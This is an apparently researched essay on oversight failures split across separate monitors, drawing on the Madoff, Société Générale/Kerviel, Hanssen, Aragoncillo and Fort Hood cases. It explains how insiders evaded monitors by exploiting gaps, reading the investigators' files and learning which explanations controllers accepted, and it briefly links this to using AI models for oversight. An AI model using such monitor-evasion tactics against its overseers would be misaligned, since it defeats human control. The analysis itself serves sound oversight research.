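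Kotz found no evidence that senior officials had interfered or that the work was influenced by personal ties to the Madoff family, including Swanson's relationship with Madoff's niece, whom he later married. But Nee said that the size and standing of Madoff's firm may have made the case seem less urgent. He was also wary of letting examiners visit the hedge funds, since contacting a firm's customers can damage it even if it has done nothing wrong. That concern is sensible in most examinations, but here it kept the examiners from another outside source of information. Kotz later told Federal News Network that the staff "just didn't fathom" that Madoff would run a Ponzi scheme. Several private firms, which had no power to demand records, had seen the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

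A single independent check of the trades could have exposed the fraud, which is Kotz's strongest evidence that the teams' shared reliance on Madoff mattered. His outside experts reran parts of the examinations, comparing the funds' account statements with independent records of what Madoff's firm had cleared and held. They concluded that this comparison would have raised a serious warning, and that further inquiry would likely have uncovered the Ponzi scheme.

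The need for further inquiry matters because Barclays and the NASD, both independent of Madoff, reported no activity where there should have been some, and SEC staff did not follow up on either answer. Barclays' reply had a possible innocent explanation, since the trades might have been made elsewhere. A similar reply from DTC would have been much harder to explain away, because shares in large American companies are normally held there whichever broker executes the order.

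Even so, the teams' shared reliance on Madoff explains more of the failure than their inexperience or narrow scope does. An inexperienced examiner can see when Madoff's totals don't match independent records, but a more expert team that used only his records would have had to infer the fraud from contradictions in his story. The actual teams found many such contradictions and asked Madoff to explain them.

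### What the SEC changed

The Inspector General's review of the two examinations made 37 recommendations, and OCIE agreed to all of them in September 2009. Several dealt with evidence that had been lost between offices. Examiners were to log every examination and write a closing report for each. OCIE was to assess tips within 30 days and start any resulting examination within 60, or report the delay to its director.

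Other recommendations dealt with the reliance on Madoff. Examiners would have to verify a sample of a firm's transactions with an independent third party, and they would get direct access to the databases of self-regulatory bodies, so that they no longer had to ask the firm for everything. In 2005 these changes would have mattered far more than the tracking system, because New York would only have learned about Washington's examination from a proper log entry a few weeks before it learned from Madoff.

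The SEC had already begun some reforms. In August 2009 it announced an Office of Market Intelligence to collect and assess the tips that different parts of the agency received. It also arranged for more than 300 examination staff to train as certified fraud examiners. It expanded its examinations of firms that acted as both brokers and advisers, so that its staff would see both the brokerage and the advisory business. POGO, a watchdog group, welcomed the SEC's commitment to reform but complained to its chairman, Mary Schapiro, that the agency had failed to act on hundreds of its Inspector General's recommendations.

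## Société Générale: 74 alerts spread across separate control departments

Jérôme Kerviel was a trader at the French bank Société Générale, which announced in January 2008 that he had cost it 4.9 billion euros. Unlike Madoff's examiners, his overseers worked for the bank too and handled his trades every week, but they never put together what they had noticed. *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's internal inspectors, lists 74 alerts about his trades. Few organisations have published such a detailed record of scattered evidence, though the bank had an interest in showing that Kerviel had deceived it.

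### The hidden bets and the separate controls

Kerviel traded "turbo" warrants, which the bank sold to customers who wanted to bet on shares and share indices. His job was to offset the risk that these sales created for the bank and to profit from small price differences between similar products. He was not supposed to make large bets on whether the market would rise or fall, and his whole desk had a risk limit of 125 million euros.

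From 2005 he made such bets anyway and hid them behind fictitious trades in the opposite direction, so that the bank's systems showed little net risk. The bets were fairly small until 2007, when he began to gamble on falling share indices. His position reached 28 billion euros in June. He closed it in August, built another of 30 billion by the end of October, and finished the year with a concealed profit of about 1.5 billion. In January 2008 he bet 49 billion euros on rising indices, more than the bank's entire capital. The bank found the position on 20 January and closed it over the next three days, losing 6.4 billion. The 2007 profit reduced the overall loss to 4.9 billion.

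Société Générale separated trading from record-keeping, unlike Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995 after one man had run both in Singapore. The middle office checked the trades that traders entered, and the back office settled them. Both belonged to an operations division that did not answer to the trading managers. Accountants compared the traders' figures with the bank's books and calculated how much capital the bank needed. Market risk staff monitored how much each desk could lose if prices moved, and counterparty risk staff monitored how much the bank could lose if the other party to a trade failed to pay.

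### What the departments noticed

The inspectors counted an email exchange as an alert if it involved control staff and revealed an anomaly in Kerviel's transactions. They classed the alert as directly linked to the fraud if they could tie the anomaly to his fraudulent positions, and as indirectly linked if the anomaly arose from many transactions, only a few of them fraudulent. The alerts run from June 2006 to January 2008.

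| Department | What it was checking | Direct link | Indirect link | No link found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle office | Trade entries and mismatches between computer systems | 12 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Operations and accounting together | Monthly differences between traders' figures and the accounts | 12 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Back office | Settlement and agreement with other parties' records | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
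| Trading division | Fees paid to brokers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accounting | Accounts within the group, unusual balances, required capital | 6 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Market risk | Limits on possible losses from price changes | 2 | 18 | 5 | 25 |
| Counterparty risk | Exposure to other parties' failure to pay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **39** | **25** | **10** | **74** |

Market risk staff had the job closest to looking for large bets, and they raised a third of the alerts. But only two of their alerts were directly linked to the fraud, because the fictitious trades made Kerviel's risk look small. In October 2007, the month his hidden position reached 30 billion euros, they reported that his desk was 10 million euros over its limit. Most of the direct evidence reached middle office staff and accountants, because the fictitious trades left discrepancies in the records that it was their job to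 clear up.

Other accounts give different totals. The inspectors' interim findings, published with Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), contain a table that adds up to 75. In the final table, the middle office and the back office each have one alert fewer, and market risk has one more. The bank was still answering questions about "75 warnings" in its *Kerviel case* (2016). A trade-press article, *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, put the number at 93. Its description matches the interim findings, but their table does not support that figure and the article does not explain it.

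### Why each alert ended with an explanation

Almost all the controllers followed their procedures, and Société Générale's inspectors found only three lapses. The procedures required staff to resolve discrepancies but not to check whether the trader's explanations were true, and often did not tell staff to inform a manager, even when the sums were very large.

In 2007, for example, accountants comparing the bank's books with those of a subsidiary found a series of differences in earnings on Kerviel's main portfolio. The first was 7 million euros, and by June one had reached 1.1 billion. The accountants were right to ask the operations division, which told them that someone had entered the wrong counterparty. But they did not take the matter to their superiors. Market risk staff blamed the anomalies they saw on familiar problems with recording trades. They notified Kerviel and his managers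 and made sure the figures returned to normal. In another case, the back office accepted an email from the middle office promising that a trade would be cancelled.

Kerviel helped controllers close their alerts by cancelling or changing the trades they asked about, which made the discrepancies disappear. The accounting firm PwC (2008), which reviewed the bank's controls for its board, found that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking that the explanation for it was accurate. Once the figures matched, a controller knew that the records were consistent but not what Kerviel had been doing.

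Some information fell into a coverage gap because nobody had to examine it. The staff who provided the deposits for futures trading only had to cover the total, so they did not analyse individual accounts. One account belonged entirely to Kerviel's main portfolio, but the staff did not know whose it was. In early November 2007, that portfolio needed up to 60 percent of the net deposits that his division owed its main German clearer. A monthly spreadsheet showed what the deposits cost each portfolio, but it went only to a manager five levels above Kerviel, and that manager was too senior to study it in detail.

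Other concerns reached people who could have acted on them. In April and May 2007, the middle office told two of Kerviel's senior managers that his explanations for certain anomalies were inconsistent, and neither reacted. In November, the derivatives exchange Eurex sent the bank two letters of inquiry, one of which mentioned purchases of nearly 1.2 billion euros in two hours. The compliance department passed Kerviel's explanation to his direct manager, who did not pursue it. That same month, the bank's own brokerage subsidiary, Fimat, began investigating the growth in business Kerviel was bringing to one of its desks. Its investigators suggested contacting the bank, but Fimat's management thought this premature.

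The division between departments therefore explains only part of the failure. The inspectors thought that further investigation of the 39 directly linked alerts could have exposed the fraud, and an unexplained difference of a billion euros is significant even in isolation. Kerviel's direct manager could also have checked his trading without help from the control departments, using a database of every trade and a tool that explained each trader's profits. The inspectors believed that consulting them regularly would have revealed the fraud. But the manager was new to managing traders and got little support. Before he arrived, Kerviel had worked for two and a half months without a direct manager, and by late March 2007 he had built a hidden position of 5.5 billion euros.

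Even so, separating the alerts made Kerviel's explanations easier to believe. One wrongly entered counterparty can pass for an ordinary mistake, but dozens of anomalies around one trader in a supposedly low-risk business would have been much harder to dismiss. PwC concluded that splitting the controls between units had made it hard to get an overview, and that the bank had no systematic way to collect warning signs and pass them to the right level.

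A joined record would probably have drawn attention to Kerviel, but it would also have flagged many innocent people. The inspectors did not publish how many alerts an ordinary trader generated, so it is hard to know how unusual 74 was. After the fraud, they searched the bank's trading divisions for transactions like Kerviel's and for similar warning signs, such as abnormal growth in profits or too little holiday. They identified 315 people whose profiles needed examination and found that none had used his methods.

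### How Kerviel met the same controllers less often

Kerviel used several kinds of fictitious trade, which reduced how often he had to deal with the same controllers. Société Générale's inspectors thought that he had exploited "a certain lack of a transversal approach", meaning that the control departments were not organised to look for problems across departments. Their interim findings pointed specifically to the operations division, which organised its staff by product. A problem with a different kind of trade could therefore go to someone who had not heard his earlier explanations.

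The list of alerts suggests that this worked only partly. Leaving aside one alert that began when Kerviel asked about his high broker fees, the list identifies 29 people who raised or handled the alerts. Several encountered his trades repeatedly. One middle office controller accounts for seven alerts between January and October 2007, an accountant for six and a market risk analyst for nine. A controller who has seen seven problems with the same trader's records can become suspicious without another department's files. Joining the departments' records would have helped little if the people reading them had continued to treat each anomaly as a separate administrative problem.

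Kerviel nevertheless had all three things an insider needs to exploit gaps deliberately. He knew how the bank divided its oversight, because he had worked as a trading assistant for more than two years and had friends in the middle and back offices. He could use his choice of trade to influence which controllers saw a problem. He also got feedback from the controllers, who brought him their questions and told him when they considered a matter resolved. He could therefore learn which trades had attracted attention and which explanations they would accept.

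The three conditions do not prove that he planned the variety of his trades around the divisions between control departments. Some kinds of fictitious trade hid his risk and others hid his profits, which could also explain the variety. But the bank's account of his methods fits deliberate use of the gaps better than luck, particularly since he forged emails on seven occasions to support his answers.

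### The assistant on the control side

Kerviel's trading assistant recorded trades for him and did the first checks on his positions and earnings. The assistant belonged to the operations division and did not report to Kerviel or his managers, so the bank regarded the role as an independent control. But Société Générale's inspectors found that the assistant had entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious trades. Seven accounting adjustments that hid Kerviel's profits, each more than 50 million euros, also appeared under the assistant's user ID. Adjustments of this kind rarely exceeded one million euros.

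On 31 December 2007 the assistant sent Kerviel an email whose subject line gave his earnings as 1,464,129,513 euros, close to the concealed profit that the inspectors later calculated. They thought nobody could have arrived at this figure without knowing about the fictitious trades.

The inspectors called this an indication of collusion but left it to the courts to confirm, because the criminal investigation prevented them from questioning the assistant. The courts never confirmed it, and the final criminal ruling, according to the bank, held Kerviel solely liable. The assistant may only have been following Kerviel's instructions.

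Even an innocent assistant could have weakened the controls, because other departments took their questions about Kerviel's trades to the assistant first. When the middle office asked about a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant got an explanation from Kerviel and passed it on unchanged. The answer seemed to come from an independent department but was really Kerviel's own, which made him a shared source. This arrangement also meant that Kerviel didn't have to answer some of the questions in person.

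### How accountants exposed the fraud in January 2008

The discovery began with eight fictitious trades that Kerviel had used to hide his profits for 2007. In early January he changed their listed counterparty from a subsidiary of the bank to a small outside broker. On 7 January the counterparty risk department's figures showed an enormous exposure to that broker. The department's staff suspected an error and passed the alert to a support team in the trading division. A member of that team asked Kerviel about it and later admitted she had not understood his reply. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, the exposure disappeared from the figures the next day, and both teams considered the problem solved.

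But on 8 January the accounting department had received its own copy of the data to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold. A week later, an accountant found that the eight trades added about 3 billion euros to the bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine that amount. The support team replied that Kerviel had cancelled the trades, but the accountants still had to decide whether to count them in the year-end calculation. Kerviel's explanation made no sense to the accountant, who told a manager.

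The alert could still have ended like the others. On 16 January the middle office reported that the paperwork was in order, relying on documents that Kerviel had forged. One manager wrongly believed that colleagues had approved his treatment of the trades. Another put off calling Kerviel because he did not consider the problem strictly his team's responsibility. But the capital figure was still wrong, and on 17 January staff from several accounting teams questioned Kerviel together. He now named a different bank as the real counterparty.

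The next morning the accounting side phoned the trading division directly, which no procedure required. Someone there was surprised by the size of the trades and by the fact that the original counterparty was only a broker. He went to see Kerviel and kept pressing him. At a meeting that evening, a colleague suggested calling a contact at the bank Kerviel had named. The call, on Saturday 19 January, revealed that the trades were fictitious, and by Sunday a team of 20 had found the hidden positions.

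Cancelling the trades had not solved the accountants' problem, so they kept asking questions until Kerviel had to change his story. His colleagues then checked the new story with someone outside the bank, a step the SEC failed to take with the share depository in Madoff's case. Having separate departments also helped. Counterparty risk staff had already closed the matter, and it came up again only because accountants were using the same trades for a different calculation. The accountants were also lucky to receive their data the day before Kerviel cancelled the trades.

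### Bringing the alerts together

The board's committee identified "fragmentation of controls between several units" as one of the weaknesses behind the late discovery. According to Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008), the bank responded by creating a body to oversee trading security across departments, with a team dedicated to preventing fraud. It also introduced checks on cancelled trades and on the full size of positions. These checks addressed coverage gaps that better communication between the existing controllers would not have closed.

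The bank also drew up rules for passing warnings up the organisation, which would automatically involve the supervisors of both the controller and the trader. Closing an alert would then no longer depend only on a conversation between the controller and the trader. PwC approved of these principles but found practical problems in April 2008. Some of the new checks flagged so many routine transactions that they burdened the staff, and technical problems had prevented the bank from introducing the planned check on futures deposits. The whole programme occupied nearly 200 people and was due to cost more than 100 million euros over two years.

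### Whether the bank knew

Kerviel's main reply was that his superiors knew what he was doing, so the controls had not failed. Mediapart reports that he insisted on this from the start, while his superiors denied it. The bank disputes that he always said this and quotes him as telling investigators, "I hid my positions by entering fictitious trades." If his superiors did know, the case would be much weaker evidence about gaps between monitors, because people who had noticed the danger would have tolerated it.

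Société Générale's inspectors found that Kerviel's first manager had let him make unauthorised bets within a single day, and that this had helped him operate more freely. But they found no evidence that any manager knew about the huge hidden positions. The inspectors worked for the bank, but Kerviel's forged emails support their conclusion, since he would have had little reason to forge them if the people overseeing him already knew.

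In June 2016, a Paris labour tribunal ruled that the bank had dismissed Kerviel unlawfully and awarded him about 450,000 euros. It found that the bank had known about his misconduct before January 2008, because it had already seen him exceed trading limits. The bank appealed, objecting that those breaches were tiny compared with the positions he had hidden. The dispute reached France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, in 2021.

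The criminal courts found Kerviel guilty of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data into a computer system. He received a five-year prison sentence in 2010, with two years suspended, and served 150 days, according to DW. The Cour de cassation upheld the conviction and sentence in March 2014 but overturned the order to repay the entire loss. Until then, French criminal courts could not reduce the compensation for a deliberate offence of this kind on the grounds that the victim had been careless. La Semaine Juridique's *Faute contre fraude* (2016) calls the change one of the most remarkable reversals in French criminal case law for decades.

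In September 2016 an appeal court in Versailles found Kerviel "partially responsible" for a loss of 4,915,610,154 euros and ordered him to pay one million (Cour de cassation, 2021). The court held that, however cunning he had been, he could not have caused such a loss without the bank's "woefully inadequate" checks, according to Business Recorder's *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank* (2016). The award was about 0.02 percent of the loss, but it is not a precise measure of his share of the blame, since he could not realistically have repaid the full amount.

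## Robert Hanssen: a spy who could read the investigators' records

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, with long breaks, from 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. For most of that time he worked in counterintelligence, the branch that catches spies. Kerviel had to guess his controllers' suspicions from their questions, but Hanssen could use the FBI's own files to look up much of what its spy-hunters were doing.

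Most of the public evidence comes from two inquiries, both of which interviewed Hanssen. William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, led the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, which published *A Review of FBI Security Programs* in 2002. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* in 2003. Much of what the two inquiries found is still classified.

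Hanssen first spied for Soviet military intelligence, from 1979 to 1981, and stopped after his wife caught him reading a message from his handlers. He spied for the KGB from 1985 to 1991 and went back to Russian intelligence in 1999. He handed over about 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks and received roughly $600,000 in cash and diamonds. He betrayed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, at least three of whom were executed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for the KGB in 1985, betrayed some of the same people, which later made Hanssen harder to find.

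### What Hanssen could see

Before he joined a counterintelligence squad, Hanssen spent hours reading Soviet espionage files in a New York file room that nobody monitored. He later worked twice in the headquarters unit that analysed Soviet intelligence. The documents he gave the KGB included a review of allegations that Soviet spies had penetrated the FBI, so both he and the KGB could read what the investigators knew.

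He also used his access to remove people who might expose him. Soviet officers working for the United States were among the few who could have told the FBI that it had a spy. Around 1980 Hanssen betrayed one of them, code-named Top Hat, because he feared the man was a threat to him. In 1985 he named three more in a letter to the KGB, in a passage about risks to his security. Ames gave the KGB the same three names, so Hanssen was not solely responsible for what happened to them.

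In 1995 the FBI introduced Automated Case Support, a computer system for its case files. That year Hanssen became the FBI's liaison at the State Department, where he had a terminal and nobody supervised him. The FBI's head of security told the Senate in *Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser* that Hanssen did not need to hack into the system because his ordinary permissions were enough. About 500 of the documents he opened should have had tighter restrictions, but much of the rest was open to FBI staff generally. When he could not open a document, he could often read an unrestricted summary of it.

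In spring 1999 Hanssen came across files from the FBI's most important search for a Russian spy. He was the spy, but the files showed that investigators suspected a CIA officer. They had meant to keep the case off the system, but colleagues had uploaded parts of it by mistake. Within a day Hanssen knew the officer's name. He also saw that the FBI had removed its surveillance devices from the officer's home and that nobody was adding new documents. He concluded that the case was closed and that the FBI might start looking elsewhere, possibly at him.

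### What he learned from finding nothing

Hanssen regularly searched the system for his own name, in several spellings, and for his home address. He looked up the code names of espionage investigations and the names of agents who worked on them. Before leaving documents for the Russians, he checked whether the FBI had identified the hiding place. He also searched administrative files for signs that the FBI had assigned anyone to watch the hiding places. When a search returned nothing, he took this as a sign that he was safe.

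This feedback was less reliable than he seems to have thought. The system hid some restricted cases completely from people without access. When someone searched for one, it sent the agent in charge a notice known as a "silent hit". Counterespionage staff also kept many of their files off the system. An empty search could therefore mean either that there was no investigation or that he could not see it. Hanssen's searches apparently never revealed the FBI's investigation of him. In November 2000, around the time it began, he told the Russians that they overestimated the FBI's ability to catch him.

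The searches were strong evidence against him, since an innocent employee would have had no reason to look up the places where a spy left documents. The system logged them, but the FBI left a coverage gap by reviewing the logs only after an allegation. Hanssen told the Webster commission that he probably would not have made such searches if anyone had been monitoring them. Regular audits might therefore have found fewer searches than the logs contain, but they would still have taken away his main way of checking whether he was safe.

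Hanssen's knowledge of the investigations probably also affected when he spied. He stopped in December 1991, when he knew that the FBI and CIA were starting a new joint search. He said he stopped out of guilt, which the Justice Department's Inspector General doubted. The collapse of the Soviet Union that month may also have been a factor. He said he started again in 1999 partly because he had discovered the case against the CIA officer and wanted to warn the Russians and "save" the man. He was also badly in debt.

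But Hanssen was often reckless, and the Inspector General rejected the idea that he was a master spy. He put Russian cash into an account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. In 1993 he approached a Russian officer in a garage and said he was an FBI agent, which led the Russian government to protest. The FBI investigated the incident but didn't identify him, and he followed the case on the bureau's computers. He deliberately exploited gaps, especially in his last years as a spy, but the FBI's internal security was so weak that a careless spy could also have lasted a long time.

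### Warning signs in separate offices

The FBI divided responsibility for security among eight headquarters divisions and 56 field offices. Different people therefore learned of different warning signs about Hanssen.

| When | Warning sign | Who knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1987 | He revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector | Colleagues and a supervisor | Colleagues informally tried to limit his access, but nobody recorded the breach |
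| 1990 | His wife found $5,000 in unexplained cash | A Chicago supervisor, who heard it from Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent | The supervisor dismissed the concern |
| 1992 | He broke into a senior colleague's computer | FBI managers, because he reported it himself | They accepted that he was demonstrating a security flaw |
| 1996 | References gave conflicting accounts of his finances and mentioned his friendship with a defector | Background investigators | Nobody followed up |
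| 1997 | Earl Pitts, an FBI agent caught spying, mentioned the 1992 break-in | The agents questioning Pitts | They did nothing because the FBI already knew about it |
| 1995–2001 | He had a password-breaking program on his office computer | Computer specialists and the manager of the security programme | The manager accepted that he needed it to install a printer |
| 1999–2001 | He searched for his own name and the sites he used | Nobody, though the system kept logs | Nobody read the logs |

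The FBI could not have assembled this list from its own records. Its disciplinary office had about 31 cases involving breaches of classified information over roughly five years, while its security section had found 149. The Webster commission could not tell how many incidents appeared in both counts, because no central office collected the cases.

A joined record might have limited the damage even if it had not exposed Hanssen as a spy. The Inspector General thought his security breaches showed that he was unfit to handle sensitive information, though not necessarily that he was a spy. Taking away his access would have left him with much less to sell. But a joined record contains only what people write down, and none of his breaches appeared in his personnel or security file. The FBI would first have needed to make staff report such incidents and have someone read the computer logs.

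### How the FBI and CIA searched for the spy

In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and the FBI lost nearly all their important Soviet sources. The FBI set up a six-person team to find out who had betrayed two of the FBI's sources. The team could not establish who had seen the files, because the FBI had not controlled access to them properly, but in September 1987 it still reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. A second FBI study, in 1988, examined more than 50 compromised operations and suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely explanation, although Hanssen had compromised most of the important operations.

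In 1991 the agencies formed a joint team. Its report two years later listed 40 CIA employees, including Ames, who had access to the lost operations, but it had no comparable list of FBI employees. After arresting Ames in 1994, the FBI kept looking for another spy and settled on the innocent CIA officer whose case Hanssen later found. The Inspector General considered this choice understandable at first, but a long investigation produced no conclusive evidence. The FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the spy might be one of them.

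The CIA could not easily challenge this, because the FBI led the search and did not keep it informed about spies found outside the CIA, such as Pitts. The Justice Department was supposed to provide another check, but it depended on the FBI for its information. The FBI sent it a 70-page report that treated the CIA officer's guilt as certain, although several senior FBI managers had serious doubts. Everyone overseeing the search was therefore relying on the FBI, which had an obvious interest in the spy turning out to work for another agency.

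### The outside evidence that identified Hanssen

In late 2000, while prosecutors were still considering the case against the CIA officer, the FBI obtained information from the Russian side that identified Hanssen. It later cleared the officer. In *Statement of FBI Director Louis J. Freeh*, Freeh credited the long joint effort with the CIA. The agencies deserve some credit for continuing to look, but their own records had led them to the wrong man.

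Outside evidence was also decisive for Société Générale, and could have been for the SEC in Madoff's case. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, ranks recruiting people inside hostile intelligence services as the most valuable way to identify spies. But an insider who learns their identities can betray these recruits before they expose the insider, as Hanssen did with Top Hat.

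Once the FBI suspected Hanssen, it gave him a job at headquarters to watch him more closely. On 18 February 2001, agents arrested him in a Virginia park after he left a package for the Russians.

### The dilemma of sharing information

The FBI's offices uploaded different amounts of information to the case system, and comparing them gives some evidence of the risk of sharing. The New York office generally refused to upload certain national security information. When it tested the system in 1995, a student intern got into several restricted files in an afternoon. Hanssen endangered only two of New York's human sources, both because other offices had uploaded information from paper documents that New York sent them. In Washington, where agents had uploaded more, the units working on Russian intelligence lost many sources.

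The Webster commission did not say how many sources each office had, and Hanssen knew the Washington programmes well, so the comparison is only suggestive. But he had also worked in New York for years, which makes it less likely that he knew too little about that office to harm it.

New York agents also worried that someone could combine harmless-looking pieces from unrestricted files into a complete picture. A joined record is meant to let a monitor combine information in this way, but a spy with access to the record can do the same.

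The commission also warned that withholding information could harm investigations if only a few people knew that useful evidence existed, and it found that some units had built private databases that security staff did not supervise. In October 2001, less than eight months after Hanssen's arrest, FBI leaders removed many of the system's restrictions because they had hampered the investigation of the September 11 attacks. The leaders did this essentially without consulting the security staff, and agents had less than a day to request exceptions.

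Still, restricting access can make detection easier. A search for a spy usually starts with a list of everyone who knew about a lost operation, and the FBI often could not produce that list because so many people could see its files. With tighter limits, Hanssen would have had less to steal and investigators would have had fewer suspects to consider.

The FBI let thousands of employees read sensitive case files, but did not give the few people looking for spies a complete record of employees' security breaches and unexplained money. The Inspector General recommended correcting both. Limiting the record to a small group of readers reduces the risk, but Hanssen's career shows that one of them could be the spy, so someone outside the group has to check who reads it. AI developers face the same problem if they use models to help with oversight.

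### Reforms and a second spy

The Inspector General made 21 recommendations in 2003, including a permanent unit to look for spies inside the FBI, a central record of adverse information about employees, and audits to detect staff who searched for investigations of themselves. The Inspector General also recommended that the FBI give a senior post in its counterespionage section to someone from the CIA or another intelligence agency, and keep possible suspects out of investigations.

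The Inspector General found that by 2007 the FBI had made significant progress on most of these. It had brought its security programmes into one division, and about 10,000 employees had to disclose their finances. It had set up the unit to look for spies, but refused for several years to free it from other duties. The central record was not yet fully working. Several offices shared information about employees, but this depended too heavily on their managers getting along, and nothing ensured that the new unit would hear about every serious concern. Monitoring of the case system had improved considerably, though the FBI had only one official instructor to train staff on the system.

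The case of Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst who passed documents to current and former Philippine officials, showed how uneven the progress was. In November 2004 a colleague saw that he had searched the case system for "Philippines" and "corruption", terms unrelated to his work. With Hanssen in mind, she told the local security officer. The officer walked through the office a couple of times to see whether anything looked unusual, but did not check the computer logs.

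In March 2005 the US immigration agency asked the FBI why Aragoncillo was involving himself in a Filipino man's immigration case. The same security officer took part in the call but took three months to connect it with the earlier warning. His office reported its concerns to headquarters, including the possibility that Aragoncillo had searched databases for foreign officials. Headquarters passed the matter to a section that handled it as misconduct unrelated to security. As in the Madoff case, the more serious suspicion was lost when one group handed the matter to another.

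A combined record might have helped headquarters, but the security officer already had both warnings and did not connect them. In late June the head of his office learned of the first warning and recommended an audit of the logs. Within two weeks the audit showed that Aragoncillo had been making searches unrelated to his work and, like Hanssen, regularly looking up his own name.

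## Fort Hood: a warning that two task forces each left to the other

On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. FBI staff in San Diego had been reading his messages to a radical cleric since December 2008. They referred him to colleagues in Washington and thought the resulting inquiry was inadequate, but let the matter drop in June 2009. Unlike Hanssen, who regularly checked what the FBI knew about him, Hasan seems to have made no effort to hide.

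Two inquiries reconstructed what happened. Lieberman and Collins (2011) wrote the first report, *A Ticking Time Bomb*, for the Senate's homeland security committee. The FBI asked William Webster, who had led one of the inquiries into Hanssen, to lead the other. This second Webster Commission interviewed everyone on the two task forces who had handled the information, repeated their database searches, and published its final report in 2012.

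### The referral to Washington

Anwar al-Aulaqi was an American-born cleric in Yemen who answered religious questions through his website and increasingly called for violence against the United States. The FBI's San Diego office was investigating him through its Joint Terrorism Task Force. Every FBI field office has one of these task forces, which combine FBI staff with officers on loan from other agencies.

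On 17 December 2008 Hasan used the website's contact form to ask whether Aulaqi would regard Muslim soldiers who had killed fellow American soldiers as martyrs. The San Diego agent in charge of the case asked military officers on his task force whether the sender was a soldier. On 7 January they found an army officer of that name at Walter Reed, a military hospital in Washington, but they misread "Comm Officer" in his record as "communications officer" instead of "commissioned officer". The agent had been considering sending an intelligence report to the Defense Department and other agencies, but he now decided against it because a communications officer might see it and learn about the Aulaqi investigation.

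Instead he sent the Washington task force a lead, the FBI's term for a request that another office investigate something. He marked it routine and discretionary, as he had with earlier leads about people who contacted Aulaqi. Under FBI rules, the recipient of a discretionary lead decided "what, if any, action to take".

The Washington supervisor did not read and assign the lead until about 25 February, nearly fifty days later. He gave it to an officer on loan from the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which mainly investigates waste and fraud. The officer first read it on 27 May, the ninetieth day, which was the informal deadline for finishing the assessment. He completed it in four hours.

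He corrected the mistake about Hasan's job and read about 65 pages of personnel records, which praised Hasan's research on Islam and military service and showed that the army had just promoted him to major. The officer concluded that the messages were part of this research and that Hasan was not involved in terrorism. He could not see the files kept by Hasan's command, in which Hasan's programme directors had ranked him in the bottom quarter. Lieberman and Collins found that an instructor and a colleague had each called Hasan a "ticking time bomb", while his official evaluations presented his extremism as useful research. The evidence was therefore split between the army and the FBI, and the army records that reached the FBI were misleading.

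### Why neither office took charge

By custom, the office that received a lead was responsible for it, but the FBI had no written policy saying so. San Diego's agent regarded Hasan as Washington's responsibility. The agent's target was Aulaqi, and he called the discovery of other suspicious people a "fringe benefit" of the investigation. But the Washington officer and his supervisor treated Hasan as part of San Diego's case. They decided not to interview Hasan, partly because an interview might reveal that the FBI was reading Aulaqi's messages. They also feared damaging Hasan's career, and FBI rules required them to use the least intrusive method that would work.

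When San Diego's agent read the assessment on about 11 June, he thought it was "slim" and the reasons for not interviewing Hasan were weak. One of his colleagues found it so strange that he suspected Hasan was a secret source for the Washington office. Washington had decided against an interview to protect San Diego's investigation, even though San Diego wanted one. A frank conversation between the two offices could have cleared this up.

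San Diego's agent knew the Washington supervisor but did not call him. The agent did not want to be "the heavy" with an officer from another agency, so he asked a military colleague on the San Diego task force to contact the Washington officer. In an email on 12 June, the colleague complained that nobody had interviewed Hasan or spoken to his commanders. The Washington officer defended his decision and offered to look again if San Diego had more information or requested "any specific action".

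San Diego made no formal request. The military colleague remembers calling a few days later and being told that Washington did not interview every Muslim who visited extremist websites. The Washington officer does not remember the call, and the FBI has no phone records that could show whether it took place. San Diego's staff then gave up, believing they had done all they could.

When no one is responsible for a hand-off, the matter can be dropped even after both sides have replied to each other. The Washington task force had offered to reconsider and received no formal request, so it could treat the matter as closed. The San Diego task force could feel it had done its duty, since it had objected and Washington had not changed its position.

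San Diego had no power to order an interview. Lieberman and Collins point out that even a mandatory lead would not have let it compel Washington to take any particular step. FBI headquarters could at least have made senior managers from the two offices discuss the case. Its counterterrorism staff received copies of the lead and the reply, but nobody told them about the disagreement and they did not intervene. The FBI normally had more senior managers settle such disputes, though this too was only a custom. The Webster Commission observed that both offices instead pushed this dispute down the chain of command, to two officers on loan who had never met.

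### Later messages that nobody linked to the first

Hasan wrote to Aulaqi sixteen times, and Aulaqi replied twice. San Diego's lead contained only the first two messages. Its agent and an analyst read the other sixteen messages in the exchange over the next five months without connecting them to the man they had referred to Washington. In these messages Hasan offered Aulaqi money, proposed a $5,000 essay prize in his honour and asked for help finding a wife. On 31 May, four days after Washington finished its assessment, he described a speaker's defence of suicide bombing and added, "The logic seems to make sense to me".

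The assessment had described Hasan's messages as "to date, unanswered", but Aulaqi had answered in February, and San Diego's staff had read both answers. They could have used their own records to correct Washington, but they did not search them. They assumed Washington had already searched them, because its reply mentioned a review of FBI databases. The Washington officer had searched some databases but did not know that the one holding the messages existed. He expected San Diego to send him anything important.

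The San Diego agent had already seen how useful a search could be. Before sending the lead in January, he searched for a reply from Aulaqi and found Hasan's second message, which praised Iran's government for speaking openly. He had marked that message as of no interest only days earlier, but he included it in the lead once he saw it beside the first.

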